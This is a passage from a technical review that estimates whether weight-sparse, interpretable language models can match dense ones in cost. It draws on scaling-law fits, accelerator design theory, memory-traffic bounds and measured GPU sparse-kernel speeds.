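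Their most striking result is that sparse models gained more than dense ones from seeing the same text many times. With about 60% of their weights at zero, sparse models matched the best possible dense model using a quarter as many nonzero weights and an eighth of the training compute. But the researchers had pushed that dense model to its lowest achievable loss on a small dataset, where extra compute helps very little. Sparsity also saved the most compute when 25% to 40% of the weights were nonzero, a share hundreds of times higher than in OpenAI's sparsest models.

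### Where the gain comes from

Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, trace the gain to the larger network that exists early in training. They found that the ordinary Chinchilla law also predicts the loss of gradually pruned models if its parameter count, N, is the average number of nonzero weights over training. Their 30 models started with 58 to 468 million weights and ended at densities of 20% or more, and the law's predictions of the loss were off by 0.016 on average. At 20% density, the average count was about twice the final count, so each remaining weight was worth about two weights in a dense model.

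If this is right, a sparse model needs as much training arithmetic as the dense model it matches, even on a chip that skips every zero, and saves arithmetic only during serving. For a model that will process 100 trillion tokens for users, Jin and colleagues calculate that pruning to 20% density would cut lifetime arithmetic by 31%. That advantage would disappear if each multiplication cost about 1.5 times as much on the sparse model's hardware as on the dense model's.

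The averaging rule must fail at some density above 0.1%. OpenAI's usual thinning schedule gives an average density of about 25%. Under the rule, the finished model would match a dense model a quarter of its full size, so running it densely would take about four times as much compute as running that smaller model. Gao and colleagues put the penalty at 100 to 1,000 times. Drori's experiments also conflict with the rule, because thinning the network faster lowered the average number of nonzero weights but slightly improved the loss.

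The choice of which weights to keep also matters. In *Sparse maximal update parameterization*, a 2024 paper from the chip company Cerebras, Dey, Bergsma and Hestness picked the nonzero positions at random and kept them fixed. When they widened a model of 111 million weights until only 12.5% were nonzero, keeping the nonzero count roughly constant, the loss barely changed. In the 2023 study, where training chose the positions, each nonzero weight at that density matched 2.63 weights in a dense model. The experiments differ in other ways, including the amount of training text, but the contrast suggests that an arbitrary pattern of zeros adds little capability.

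Restricting where the nonzero weights can fall also reduces how much each one is worth. When Frantar and colleagues allowed only one nonzero weight in each group of four, each was worth 1.62 dense weights, compared with 2.16 when the same number could fall anywhere.

### How training settings distort the comparison

A sparse model can look worse than it is if researchers train it with settings chosen for a dense one. If only 16 of a neuron's 2,048 weights are nonzero, a density of 1 in 128, the weighted total of its inputs is typically about 11 times smaller (the square root of 128) than in a dense model. The network's signals shrink, and so does the effect of each training step.

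Dey and colleagues correct for this with a method called SµPar. It starts from the settings of a dense model of the same width and divides two of them by the density, the fraction of weights that are nonzero. These are the variance of the starting weights and the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's steps. When 1 in 128 weights is nonzero, the starting weights are about 11 times larger than in the dense model and the learning rate is 128 times larger. Researchers can then tune a small dense model and reuse its settings for large sparse ones.

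In models with 610 million weights, counting zeros, SµPar cut the loss by up to 11.9% compared with standard settings, with the largest improvement at 0.8% density, the lowest tested. An older method, µP, which adjusts for width but not density, came within 1.9% of SµPar, so most of the improvement had little to do with sparsity. In a separate test, the researchers searched for the best learning rate at each density, and standard settings trailed SµPar by only 0.8% on average.

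Small differences in loss matter here because loss changes slowly with model size. According to the 2023 fit, if a dense language model with 85 million weights trained on 65 billion tokens had about 17% fewer weights, its loss would be 1.9% higher. With about a third as many weights, its loss would be 11.9% higher. A badly tuned sparse model could therefore make the model factor look three times worse than it is.

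SµPar does not directly apply to OpenAI's models because it assumes that the nonzero weights are in random, fixed positions. When Dey and colleagues tried it with methods that keep the largest weights, as OpenAI's method does, it overcorrected.

Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Wu and colleagues got their best results by dividing the learning rate by the density, much as SµPar does, whereas Jin and colleagues found that dense settings were the best or nearly the best for gradual pruning. These findings may be compatible, because Jin's models were dense for the first part of training and never went below 20% density, and the search covered only three learning rates, each four times the one before.

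Unequal amounts of training text can distort the comparison in the other direction. In 2022 Cerebras reported that a sparse model could match a dense one about five times its size, roughly double the gain in the later fits. But Frantar and colleagues point out that the sparse model had trained on more than five times as much text. For a comparable case, their law predicts a loss of 1.48 for the sparse model and 1.54 for the dense one. With the same amount of text as the sparse model, the dense model would have a predicted loss of 1.40, well below the sparse model's.

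### From 1 in 16 to 1 in 1,000

OpenAI's sparsest models have a density of 0.1%, about a sixtieth of the lowest density in any of these fits. At that density, the extrapolated model factor is 0.28 in the 2023 fit and 0.50 in the 2026 fit. Dividing by the density gives about 280 or 500 weight positions in the sparse model for each weight in the dense one. Both figures fall within the range of 100 to 1,000 that Gao and colleagues estimated for the whole penalty. The two sets of results therefore don't conflict, but the support is weak because any model factor from 0.1 to 1 would give a figure in that range.

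If the extrapolation is roughly right, a sparse model could be as cheap to serve as a dense one only on a chip with a hardware factor of at most 2 to 3.6. A sparse equivalent of GPT-3 would also need 45 to 90 billion nonzero weights, rather than the 17.5 billion it would need if each one replaced ten dense weights.

The extrapolation is doubtful because results at 10% density are a poor guide to what happens at 0.1%. Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, relate a sparse format's capacity to how well it can reproduce random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Keeping the largest 10% of such numbers and setting the rest to zero preserves about 44% of their total squared size, while keeping the largest 0.1% preserves only about 1.3%. Panferov and colleagues found that formats behave most differently from one another when they reproduce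 almost nothing of the original, as happens at 0.1% density.

The scaling studies also optimise only for loss, while OpenAI accepts sparse embeddings, small attention heads and sparse activations to make its models readable. Jin's and Dey's models keep their embeddings dense, and none of the scaling laws includes a term for sparse activations. Sparse activations may require only a moderately larger model, since Korznikov and colleagues cut the number of active neurons eightfold at equal loss by making the MLP about 2.3 times as wide. But nobody has measured the combined effect of OpenAI's choices, which could push the model factor above the extrapolated range.

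Sparse models have an advantage over dense ones with the same number of nonzero weights only when training continues well past the length that makes the best use of a dense model's compute. For language models at 50% density, Frantar and colleagues estimate that training must be just under three times that length on an ideal chip that skips zeros, and about 70 times on one that multiplies by them. Yet in OpenAI's experiments, longer training generally made circuits larger, so the long training that makes each nonzero weight most valuable may also make the model harder to interpret.

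Better training could improve the model factor. Panferov and colleagues raised the capacity of sparse models by more than 20% at some densities by changing the training method. Gao and colleagues think their own procedure searches inefficiently for the best positions for the nonzero weights.

The model factor also leaves out arithmetic that doesn't involve weights. For example, the arithmetic for comparing tokens in attention grows with the model's width even if nearly all the weights are zero. In Dey's experiment, the widened model at 12.5% density needed twice as much training arithmetic as the dense one, partly for this reason and partly because its embeddings were still dense.

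In OpenAI's models the effect could be larger. If the heads together are as wide as the residual stream, a model with 8 layers, 2,048 channels and 256 tokens needs about 8 million multiplications (2 × 8 × 2,048 × 256) to compute attention for the last token. The sparse models in OpenAI's main comparison have 0.9 to 7.4 million nonzero weights, so attention could take more multiplications than all of a model's nonzero weights. Sparse activations might let a chip skip some of this work, but skipping zero weights would not reduce it.

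Directly measuring the capability per nonzero weight at 0.1% density would take little compute by current standards. Someone would need to train a series of small dense models on the same Python code and find which size matches the loss of each sparse model. The dense models would probably need no more than tens of millions of weights, and OpenAI has already released the sparse ones.

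## Theory: what any hardware must pay for irregular connections

If the scaling fits hold at a density of 0.1%, a sparse model can match a dense one on serving cost only when the hardware factor h is at most 2 to 3.6. Gao and colleagues argue that h will always be above 1 on any chip, but sparse models can compete without h falling to 1.

### The chip-area argument

The baseline for this argument is the systolic array, the grid of arithmetic units in Google's TPU chips and, on a smaller scale, in NVIDIA's tensor cores. *Trapezoid* (Yang, Emer and Sanchez) describes a grid of P by P units in which each unit holds one weight and connects only to its neighbours. On every clock cycle, P input numbers enter along one edge. Each unit multiplies its input by its weight, adds the product to a running total from the unit beside it, and passes the input and the new total to its neighbours. With P =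 128, the grid performs 16,384 multiplications per cycle while only 128 numbers enter and 128 leave. Because the links between neighbours are short, nearly all the area goes to arithmetic.

This layout can't skip zeros, because a weight multiplies the wrong input unless its place in the grid matches its place in the matrix.

Gao and colleagues argue that because tiles would be mostly zeros, a chip for sparse models has to move each nonzero weight individually, possibly from any memory location to any arithmetic unit. The wires for these connections take up area that a systolic array would fill with arithmetic units. A sparse chip therefore performs fewer multiplications than a systolic array of the same size, and Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models cannot match dense ones in kernel efficiency.

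How much area the wiring takes depends on the design. *SIGMA* (Qin, Samajdar and colleagues, 2020) describes a chip that packs nonzero weights side by side so that no unit holds a zero. The weights are then easy to place, but the activations are harder to deliver, because each unit needs the input that matches its weight. The simplest network for delivering them is a crossbar, which has a switch for every pair of input and output, or 16,384 switches for 128 inputs and 128 outputs. SIGMA uses a Benes network, which connects N inputs to N outputs through 2 log₂ N + 1 levels of N small switches. That is 1,920 switches for N = 128 and about 21,500 for N = 1,024, compared with more than a million in a crossbar of the larger size.

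Networks that use less power can be slower. In *Scale-out Systolic Arrays* (2022), a Benes network linking 256 arrays uses one-eighth as many watts per byte as a crossbar, but its delays add about 50% to the cycles for each tile.

Yang and colleagues estimate that SIGMA's network, which routes inputs within each row of units, adds about 30% to the area of a dense array. If every unit stayed busy, h would be about 1.3, measured by area.

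However, SIGMA works well only when more than about 1% of the weights are nonzero. According to Yang and colleagues, multipliers and adders take up less than 5 to 10% of the area in chips designed for lower densities. The rest is mostly on-chip memory and circuits for finding and combining nonzero entries. This implies an h of at least 10 to 20 relative to a grid that is almost all arithmetic.

That range may be too pessimistic for weight-sparse transformers. Most of those chips multiply two very sparse matrices, as in graph analysis and scientific computing. A weight-sparse transformer multiplies very sparse weights by much denser activations, so a chip can look up a weight's position once and multiply that weight by a row of activations, one per token in the batch. Yang and colleagues designed their chip partly for this combination, which they say earlier accelerators handled poorly.

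Designers can also recover some of the area by leaving out multipliers. *VUSA* (2025) reports that all the earlier designs for unstructured sparsity that it reviews add area. It proposes a modified systolic array that saves area because it has fewer physical multipliers than a dense array covering the same positions.

### From lower efficiency to higher cost

The wiring argument shows that h is greater than 1, but a sparse model costs more to serve only if h is greater than N_d/L0, the number of dense weights that each nonzero weight replaces. The argument therefore doesn't establish Gao and colleagues' broader conclusion that training interpretable frontier models from scratch will be infeasible because unstructured sparse networks are unlikely ever to approach dense efficiency.

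The table multiplies three values of h by four possible model factors. The middle two model factors come from extrapolating the scaling fits to 0.1% density, and the outer two are the ends of the range implied by OpenAI's cost estimate. A result below 1 means the sparse model is cheaper to serve.

| Hardware factor | Model factor 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
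| 10 | 1 | 2.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 5.6 | 10 | 20 |

So the conclusion depends on the hardware overhead and the model factor, neither of which the wiring argument determines. With SIGMA's 30% overhead, the sparse model would be cheaper than the dense model unless the model factor were close to 1. With the overheads of chips built for very sparse matrices, the sparse model would usually cost several times as much as the dense one, though still far less than 100 to 1,000 times as much.

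Speed comparisons between sparse and dense chips don't settle the question either. Qin and colleagues report that SIGMA performs 5.7 times better than systolic arrays on irregular sparse matrices, but the systolic arrays in that comparison have to process the zeros. In practice, an interpretable model competes with a smaller dense model that has almost no zeros to process.

Training also needs both kinds of hardware, because the dense gradient computation suits a systolic array. A chip that gave up most of its arithmetic units to handle sparse weights would compute those gradients slowly.

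### The energy of moving a number

Routing uses energy as well as area. To send a bit along a wire, a chip must charge the wire, which takes energy E = ½CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge the wire holds per volt. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) explains that capacitance rises in proportion to length, so sending a bit twice as far takes at least twice as much energy. Each unit in a systolic array passes numbers only to the next unit, but in an irregular network a number may have to cross the chip.

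*RPU* (2026) estimates that moving data within a memory chip takes 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit per millimetre. It also cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, a type of external memory used with AI accelerators. At these rates, moving a 16-bit number 0.1 millimetres to a neighbouring unit takes about 0.3 picojoules, moving it 5 millimetres takes 16, and reading it from HBM3e takes 55. SIGMA uses 22.33 watts to perform 10.8 trillion operations a second, or about 4 picojoules for a multiplication and an addition, including the routing. Moving a number across the chip can therefore use several times as much energy as the arithmetic, and reading it from external memory more than ten times as much.

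Newer manufacturing makes this imbalance worse. In 2014, Horowitz published a widely used table of these energy figures for 45-nanometre chips. *Exstill* (2026) compares it with later figures from Jouppi and colleagues. The energy used by arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, while the energy used by reads from small on-chip memories fell by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4 and that used by wires by a factor of less than 2. The energy to read external memory through a conventional interface did not change. If a dense model reuses each number many times and a sparse one can't, the dense model gains more from each new generation, so h tends to rise when measured in energy.

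Keeping the data on one piece of silicon avoids the transfers that use the most energy. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), reading a byte from external memory takes about 100 times as much energy as reading it from on-chip memory. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports that Cerebras's wafer-sized chip used 34,454 times less energy per byte over 161 millimetres than an H100 system sending data over NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs. That ratio is hard to trust because the paper's formula divides power by time, but energy is power multiplied by time.

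### Lower bounds on memory traffic

Theorists have proved lower bounds on how much data any program must move to multiply by a sparse matrix. Their model has a fast memory that holds M numbers and an unlimited slow memory. Data moves between the two in blocks of B numbers, and they count the blocks moved.

Bender, Brodal and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Sparse Matrix Dense Vector Multiplication in the I/O-Model*, analyse a sparse matrix times a single vector, which corresponds to processing one token. The matrix is N by N, with an average of k nonzero entries per column. A naive program may fetch a whole block to use one number from it, so it can need about kN transfers. If the program can choose the order in which it stores the nonzero entries, it can group related ones and need only about

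(kN / B) × log_(M/B)(N / kM)

transfers, with the logarithm never counted as less than 1. No program can do better than the cheaper of these two methods by more than a constant factor. The first part of the formula is roughly the cost of reading the nonzero weights once, and the logarithm is the extra cost of irregularity. When the vector fits in fast memory, the logarithm counts as 1. The residual stream in most of OpenAI's sparse models has only 2,048 channels, so for one token at a time this extra cost disappears.

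The proof assumes that the program only adds and multiplies, never subtracting or dividing, and that k is at most the cube root of N. It concerns the worst arrangement of the nonzero entries, but Bender and colleagues show that a random arrangement almost always needs at least half as many transfers.

Gleinig, Ben-Nun and Hoefler (2023), in *A Theory of I/O-Efficient Sparse Neural Network Inference*, give tighter limits for a whole network processing one input, assuming that numbers move one at a time instead of in blocks. For a network with W connections and N neurons, of which I are inputs and S are outputs,

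W + N + S ≤ transfers ≤ 2(W + N − I).

The lower limit holds because the program must read every connection and every neuron's starting value, and write every output. To stay within the upper limit, the program finishes one neuron before starting the next, so each connection requires at most two reads, one for the connection and one for its input. Irregularity can therefore at most double the traffic, even if the fast memory holds only three numbers. But Gleinig and colleagues count a weight and its two position numbers as a single value, so this result leaves out the extra data needed to store positions.

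Irregular connections reduce efficiency more when a chip processes many tokens together. The activations then form a dense matrix. If the weights are also dense, a program can use each number it loads about √M times, where M is how many numbers fit in fast memory. Greiner and Jacob (2010), in *The I/O Complexity of Sparse Matrix Dense Matrix Multiplication*, find that with sparse weights of density p, a program can use each number at most about √(pM) times for the hardest patterns. This limit applies when M is at least 1/p but fast memory is too small for all the nonzero weights.

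Suppose the fast memory holds a million numbers for each matrix. With dense weights, it holds a tile of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and the matching activations for 1,000 tokens, so each weight is used 1,000 times per load. At 0.1% density, a million nonzero weights come from a tile of about 31,600 by 31,600. The memory then has room for the matching activations of only about 32 tokens, so each weight is used about 32 times per load. Making the matrix a thousand times sparser therefore cuts multiplications by a factor of 1,000 but memory traffic by a factor of only about 32.

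*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts current data-centre chips at about 300 operations for each byte they can read from memory, which is about 300 multiplications for each 16-bit number. A dense model with a reuse of 1,000 would keep the arithmetic units busy. A sparse model with a reuse of 32 would run at about a tenth of the chip's peak speed, so h would be about 9. With the extrapolated model factors of 0.28 to 0.50, the serving penalty would be about 3 to 5. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the theorem ignores constant factors.

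This theorem also applies only to algorithms that don't use subtraction, so it doesn't cover the fastest known methods for dense matrices. *The Input/Output Complexity of Sparse Matrix Multiplication* (2014) extends the theory to multiplying two sparse matrices, which is relevant because OpenAI's models also zero most of their activations.

OpenAI's models are small enough to avoid the limit on reuse. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix at 0.1% density has about 4,200 nonzero weights, which take up roughly 14 kilobytes including their positions. But each column has about two nonzero weights, so an activation fetched from slow memory is used in only about two multiplications. An efficient chip would have to keep the activations in fast memory from one layer to the next.

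### The cost of recording positions

If every arrangement of the nonzero weights is equally likely, the smallest possible number of position bits per nonzero weight at density p is

[−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] / p.

This gives 2 bits at 50% density and 11.4 bits at 0.1%. A simple format can come close to this minimum, since a column number in a matrix 2,048 entries wide takes 11 bits, plus a little more to mark where each row ends. These bits help a sparse weight carry more information than a dense one, but the chip has to store and read them.

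The table shows how much larger a nonzero weight becomes when stored with its position.

| Density | Bits for the position | With 16-bit weights | With 8-bit weights | With 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| 10% | 4.7 | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| 1% | 8.1 | 1.5× | 2.0× | 3.0× |
| 0.1% | 11.4 | 1.7× | 2.4× | 3.9× |

Using fewer bits per weight shrinks the weights but not the stored positions of the nonzero ones. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights shrinks a dense model to a quarter of its size, but shrinks a model at 0.1% density only from 27.4 bits per nonzero weight to 15.4. With the extrapolated model factors, a sparse model would take up 0.5 to 0.9 times as many bytes as its dense equivalent when both use 16-bit weights, and 1.1 to 1.9 times as many when both use 4-bit weights. Narrower weights could therefore cancel the sparse model's advantage in memory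 traffic, even if it tolerated them as well as a dense model does.

These bytes matter most when a chip serves a single user, because it then uses each weight only once per read. *Exstill* gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model whose 16-bit weights take up 16 gigabytes. Work tied to those weights takes about 2.8 of the 3.85 milliseconds per token. Extra bits for positions would add directly to that time.

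If the chip instead serves 256 users together, it can read each weight and its position once and use them for 256 tokens. The 11.4 position bits then add less than 0.05 bits of traffic per multiplication. Large batches don't reduce the activation traffic per multiplication, because each token has its own activations. That traffic could be substantial, since a sparse model with the same number of layers as its dense equivalent but 280 to 500 times as many weight positions would be about 17 to 22 times as wide.

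The chip-area argument, by contrast, matters little when a chip serves a single user. Reading a 16-bit weight takes two bytes and supports one multiplication and one addition, so the model needs about one operation per byte. The chip can perform 300 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so nearly all its arithmetic units are idle. A sparse chip with a twentieth as much arithmetic per square millimetre would still have more than it could use, and its speed would depend on how many bytes it had to read.

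### Limits that no chip can avoid

Much of this overhead arises because a chip reuses one set of arithmetic units for millions of weights. It has to store the weights elsewhere, fetch them, look up their positions and route the matching inputs. The bounds on memory traffic and the overhead of reading positions apply only to chips that work this way. A chip with a separate circuit for every nonzero weight, and with the connections built in as wires, would not have to fetch weights or look up their positions, because the wiring would fix their positions. However, it couldn't switch to a different network, and a larger model would need more circuits.

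Even that chip would be subject to the model factor, and it would need energy to send signals over a distance and space for the wires. Suppose the chip is a flat square with sides of length s, and each of its L0 connections spans a fixed fraction of its width. The total length of wire is then proportional to L0 × s, and the room for wire is proportional to s². To fit the wires, s has to grow in proportion to L0, so doubling the number of connections quadruples the area. A dense grid needs only twice the area for twice the weights, because all its links are short.

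A chip can save this space by sending signals in turn over shared wires, but this takes longer. The other option is to keep most connections short by training the network to favour connections between neurons that sit close together on the chip. The area could then grow much more slowly, but restricting where the zeros can fall could raise the loss or make the circuits harder to read.

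## GPU benchmarks: how fast sparse kernels run

A GPU kernel can exploit zeros in two main ways. It can skip the multiplications, which usually means moving the work to the slower general-purpose cores. Or it can keep the work on the tensor cores, multiply the zeros as usual, and save only the time needed to fetch them from memory. The first suits very sparse matrices, and the second suits matrices that are about half full. Most recent kernels for language models target half-full matrices, so their results are hard to apply to interpretable models.

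### The break-even density on an H100

An H100's tensor cores have about 16.5 times the peak speed of its general-purpose cores (989 against 60 trillion operations a second). If both ran at the same fraction of their peak speed, the general-purpose cores would finish first at densities below about 6%, where they have less than 1/16.5 as many multiplications to do. *Flash-LLM* (2023) puts the ratio at 16 for the A100, the H100's predecessor, so it barely changed between the two generations.

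In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the crossover occurs when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, which they call "sub-1% sparsity". This implies a hardware factor of about 100. The difference in peak speed accounts for a factor of 16.5, and the remaining factor of 6 arises because the general-purpose cores reach a smaller fraction of their peak speed on scattered data.

If the hardware factor is still 100 at the 0.1% density of OpenAI's sparsest models, a sparse kernel would take a tenth as long as a dense kernel that multiplies every zero. With the extrapolated model factors of 0.28 to 0.50, the serving penalty would fall from 280–500 to 28–50. Software for existing chips could therefore remove about nine-tenths of the serving penalty, but the remaining penalty would still rule out most commercial uses.

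### Decoding, prompt processing and training

This break-even assumes that arithmetic limits the chip's speed. Whether it does depends on how many tokens the chip processes together. During decoding, when a model writes a reply, it produces one token at a time for each user, so the chip reads every weight to process a handful of tokens. When the model processes a prompt or trains, it handles thousands of tokens together and uses each weight thousands of times per read.

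Fan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SpInfer*, express this as the number of operations per byte of memory traffic. For a weight matrix with M rows, a batch of N tokens and weights that take up 1/C of their dense size, it is

M × N / (M/C + N).

With 28,672 rows, 16 tokens and dense weights (C = 1), the result is about 16 operations per byte, far below the 300 or so needed to keep a data-centre chip's arithmetic units busy. Storing the weights in half the space raises the result to about 32 and nearly doubles the speed, even if the chip still multiplies every zero. With dense weights, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at around 300 tokens. Beyond that, compressing the weights helps little, and a sparse kernel has to speed up the arithmetic itself.

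Most kernel developers have concentrated on decoding at around 50% density, because they start from finished dense models, and removing many more weights than that badly damages the model. Lu and colleagues found that, with the better of two pruning methods, the perplexity of Llama 7B (the exponential of its loss, so lower is better) rises from 5.47 to 6.88 when half the weights are removed, and to 68.8 when 70% are removed. Interpretable models are trained with their zeros in place, so they don't face this limit.

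### How a bitmap kernel works

Fan and colleagues' SpInfer kernel reduces memory traffic while still using the tensor cores. It works in four steps.

Before the model runs, a program cuts each weight matrix into 8 by 8 tiles. For each tile, it stores a 64-bit bitmap, with a 1 for each nonzero weight and a 0 for each zero, and a packed list of the nonzero values in order. Four tiles make a 16 by 16 block, the size that one tensor-core instruction accepts.

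Second, a group of threads copies a set of bitmaps and packed values, along with the matching activations, from main memory into the small, fast memory on the chip.

Third, the threads rebuild the dense tile. Each of 32 threads handles two of the 64 positions. Suppose a bitmap begins 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 1. The fourth thread handles the seventh and eighth positions, which both contain a 1. It counts the 1s in the first six positions. There are two, so the seventh position gets the third value in the packed list, and the eighth gets the fourth value without another count. If a position contains a 0, the thread fills in a zero. The kernel therefore doesn't need to store a separate address for each weight.

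Fourth, the tensor cores multiply the rebuilt block, zeros included, while the general-purpose cores decode the next one.

The kernel therefore saves no multiplications. In a profiling run, it used 91.5% of the available memory bandwidth but only 19.1% of the tensor cores' capacity, so the wasted arithmetic added almost no running time.

The storage format limits how much faster it can run. With 16-bit weights, the bitmap adds one bit for every position, so a matrix of density p takes up p + 1/16 of its dense size. The best possible speedups are therefore 1.51 at 60% density, 1.78 at 50% and 2.76 at 30%. Fan and colleagues measured averages of 1.46, 1.66 and 1.90, which are close to the limit at 60% and 50% density but well short of it at 30%.

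The same formula shows why this format doesn't suit interpretable models. Even an almost empty matrix takes up a sixteenth of its dense size, so the kernel can be at most 16 times as fast as a dense one. At 0.1% density, the format would use 1,000 bits of bitmap to locate each nonzero 16-bit weight. Fan and colleagues recommend other kernels when more than 90% of the weights are zero.

### Measured speeds

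*MACKO* (Macko and Boža, 2025) uses a different format. It stores the distance from each nonzero weight to the next in 4 bits, which covers gaps of up to 16 positions, and splits longer gaps by inserting an extra zero. The threads add up the distances to recover each weight's position, then multiply on the general-purpose cores. Adding the distances takes extra arithmetic, but the cores have spare capacity in single-token decoding. *DELTA4*, an ICLR 2026 paper by the same authors, reports the same gain of 1.2 to 1.5 times at 50% density.

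Kim, Lee and Do (2026), in *Unified Static–Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference*, both remove weights and skip activations that are close to zero. They store the weights column by column, so the kernel doesn't have to read the column that matches a skipped activation. If half the weights are zero and the kernel skips half the columns, it reads about a quarter of the weights. Like Macko and Boža, they use the general-purpose cores for decoding. On the GPUs they tested, tensor cores multiplying a matrix by a single vector reach only about a quarter of the general-purpose cores' peak speed.

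*Beyond FLOPs* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of shrinking the same model within one software framework. None of the representative methods in its taxonomy leaves the zeros unstructured, but the results help to show how regularity affects speed and accuracy. Removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B made decoding 1.91 times as fast, close to the ideal of 2, but produced an average accuracy gap of 30%. Removing half the weights in the 2:4 pattern made decoding only 1.14 times as fast, but the gap was smaller, at 11%.

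The table below compares single kernels with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for dense multiplication, and whole models with dense versions of the same models.

| Study | GPU or model | Tokens at once | Density | What was timed | Speed relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | RTX 4090 | Small batches | 30–60% | Kernel | 1.79× on average |
| Fan and colleagues | A6000 | Small batches | 30–60% | Kernel | 1.51× on average |
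| Fan and colleagues | OPT models, RTX 4090 | 8–32 | 40% | Whole model | 1.42× on average |
| Macko and Boža | RTX 4090 | 1 | 50% / 30% / 5% | Kernel | 1.3× / 1.96× / 5.62× |
| Macko and Boža | Llama-2-7B, RTX 4090 | 1 | 50% / 10% | Whole model | 1.5× / 3.8× |
| Kim and colleagues | A10G / L4 | 1 | 25–49% after skipping | Kernel | 1.88× / 2.11× on average |
| Lu and colleagues | H100 | 16 and 32 | 50% | Kernel | Faster than dense; up to 1.64× as fast as SpInfer |
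| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 2:4 pattern | Decoding | 50% | Whole model | 1.14× on average |

Each speedup converts to a hardware factor, h = 1 / (speedup × density). For the Macko and Boža kernel, h is about 1.5 at 50% density, 1.7 at 30% and 3.6 at 5%. All three are far below 100, because memory traffic limits single-token decoding and a sparse weight takes only slightly more memory than a dense one.

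At moderate densities, h is low enough for sparse models to compete. In the whole-model test at 10% density, h was about 2.6. The scaling fits put the model factor at that density between 0.36 and 0.45, so the serving penalty would be between 0.9 and 1.2. A sparse model trained from scratch could therefore already cost about the same to run for a single user on a consumer GPU as a dense model of equal loss. But a network with a tenth of its weights nonzero is 100 times as dense as OpenAI's sparsest models, and nobody has shown that it would be as readable.

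### Which kernel first beat dense multiplication

Fan and colleagues say that SpInfer was the first kernel to turn unstructured pruning into practical gains for language models, and that it beats cuBLAS even when only 30% of the weights are zero. Lu and colleagues write that no earlier kernel beat dense multiplication at moderate sparsity, and that theirs is the first to do so on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in data-centre chips.

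The first part of the later claim is too broad, since Fan and colleagues did beat cuBLAS, though on the RTX 4090 and A6000, which use slower graphics memory. An H100's main memory delivers the compressed weights faster than the general-purpose cores can decode the bitmaps, so the decoding that SpInfer hides on other GPUs becomes the bottleneck. Both claims can be true if the later one covers only GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and densities around 50%. The density limit is needed because Gao and colleagues report that sparse kernels already beat dense ones at densities below 1%.

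Lu and colleagues solved the problem by leaving most weights in a form that needs no decoding. Their format builds on the 2:4 pattern, which the H100's tensor cores can read directly. When a group of four positions has more than two nonzero weights, the surplus weights move into empty slots in other groups, and 4-bit distances record their original and new positions. About 18% of the nonzero weights have to move. While the tensor cores multiply one tile, the general-purpose cores extract the displaced weights from the next one. Fewer than 1% of the weights don't fit in any slot, and the kernel handles those as an ordinary list. On OPT-30B, with half the weights zero and 16 users at a time, the whole model produced 26% more tokens per second with this kernel than with SpInfer.

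The H100 results show the risk of relying on any one kernel. Memory, tensor cores and general-purpose cores improve at different rates, so a kernel that is faster than the alternatives on one GPU can be slower on another, even with the same model.

None of this helps much when arithmetic is the bottleneck. With long prompts, SpInfer is up to 11.8% slower than cuBLAS, because it does all the dense arithmetic and must also decode the compressed weights. Lu and colleagues also report slower prompt processing than cuBLAS, and Kim and colleagues find no consistent gain. Even the tensor cores' built-in support for 2:4 sparsity can at most double the speed, according to *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026). Training is also limited by arithmetic, so kernels that save only memory traffic would do little to make interpretable models cheaper to train.

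### Why 99% inactive neurons give only 20% more speed

Activation sparsity has sped up models even when arithmetic is the limit. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and NVIDIA, 2026) reports faster training and faster processing of long inputs on H100s. Its models keep dense weights but are trained so that few neurons fire.

Each MLP in these models has three weight matrices, called gate, up and down. For an input x, a neuron with gate weights w_g, up weights w_u and down weights w_d adds

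ReLU(x · w_g) × (x · w_u) × w_d

to the layer's output. If the gate value, ReLU(x · w_g), is zero, the neuron contributes nothing and the chip can skip its up and down weights. During training, a small penalty on the size of the activations pushes most of them to zero. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in each MLP fired for the average token. The model's mean accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% without the penalty.

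The first kernel computes the gate values for all neurons on the tensor cores, one tile at a time. Before a tile leaves the chip, the kernel packs each token's positive values at the start of that token's row in the tile and records how many values there are and which neurons they belong to. The researchers call this format TwELL, for tile-wise ELLPACK, after an older format that packs whole rows. Packing whole rows would force thread groups working on different tiles to wait for one another, or require another pass through memory, and packing within tiles avoids both.

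The second kernel assigns 32 threads to each token. The threads go through the token's list of active neurons. For each neuron, they load its up weights w_u, compute x · w_u, multiply the result by the stored gate value, and add the neuron's down weights, scaled by this product, to the output. The kernel skips the up and down calculations for all other neurons.

With over 99% of neurons inactive, sparse kernels made a 1.5-billion-weight model 18.8% faster on inputs of 2,048 tokens. Across four model sizes, the gain ranged from 17% at 0.5 billion weights to 20.5% at 2 billion.

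The gain is small because much of the model stays dense. The chip has to compute the gate values to find which are zero, so the gate matrix, a third of the MLP's arithmetic, still needs a full dense multiplication. Attention also runs as before. Suppose the MLPs take two-thirds of the running time. If the up and down matrices took no time, what remained would be the third spent outside the MLPs plus a third of the MLPs' two-thirds, or 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9 of the original time. The model could then be at most 1.8 times as fast.

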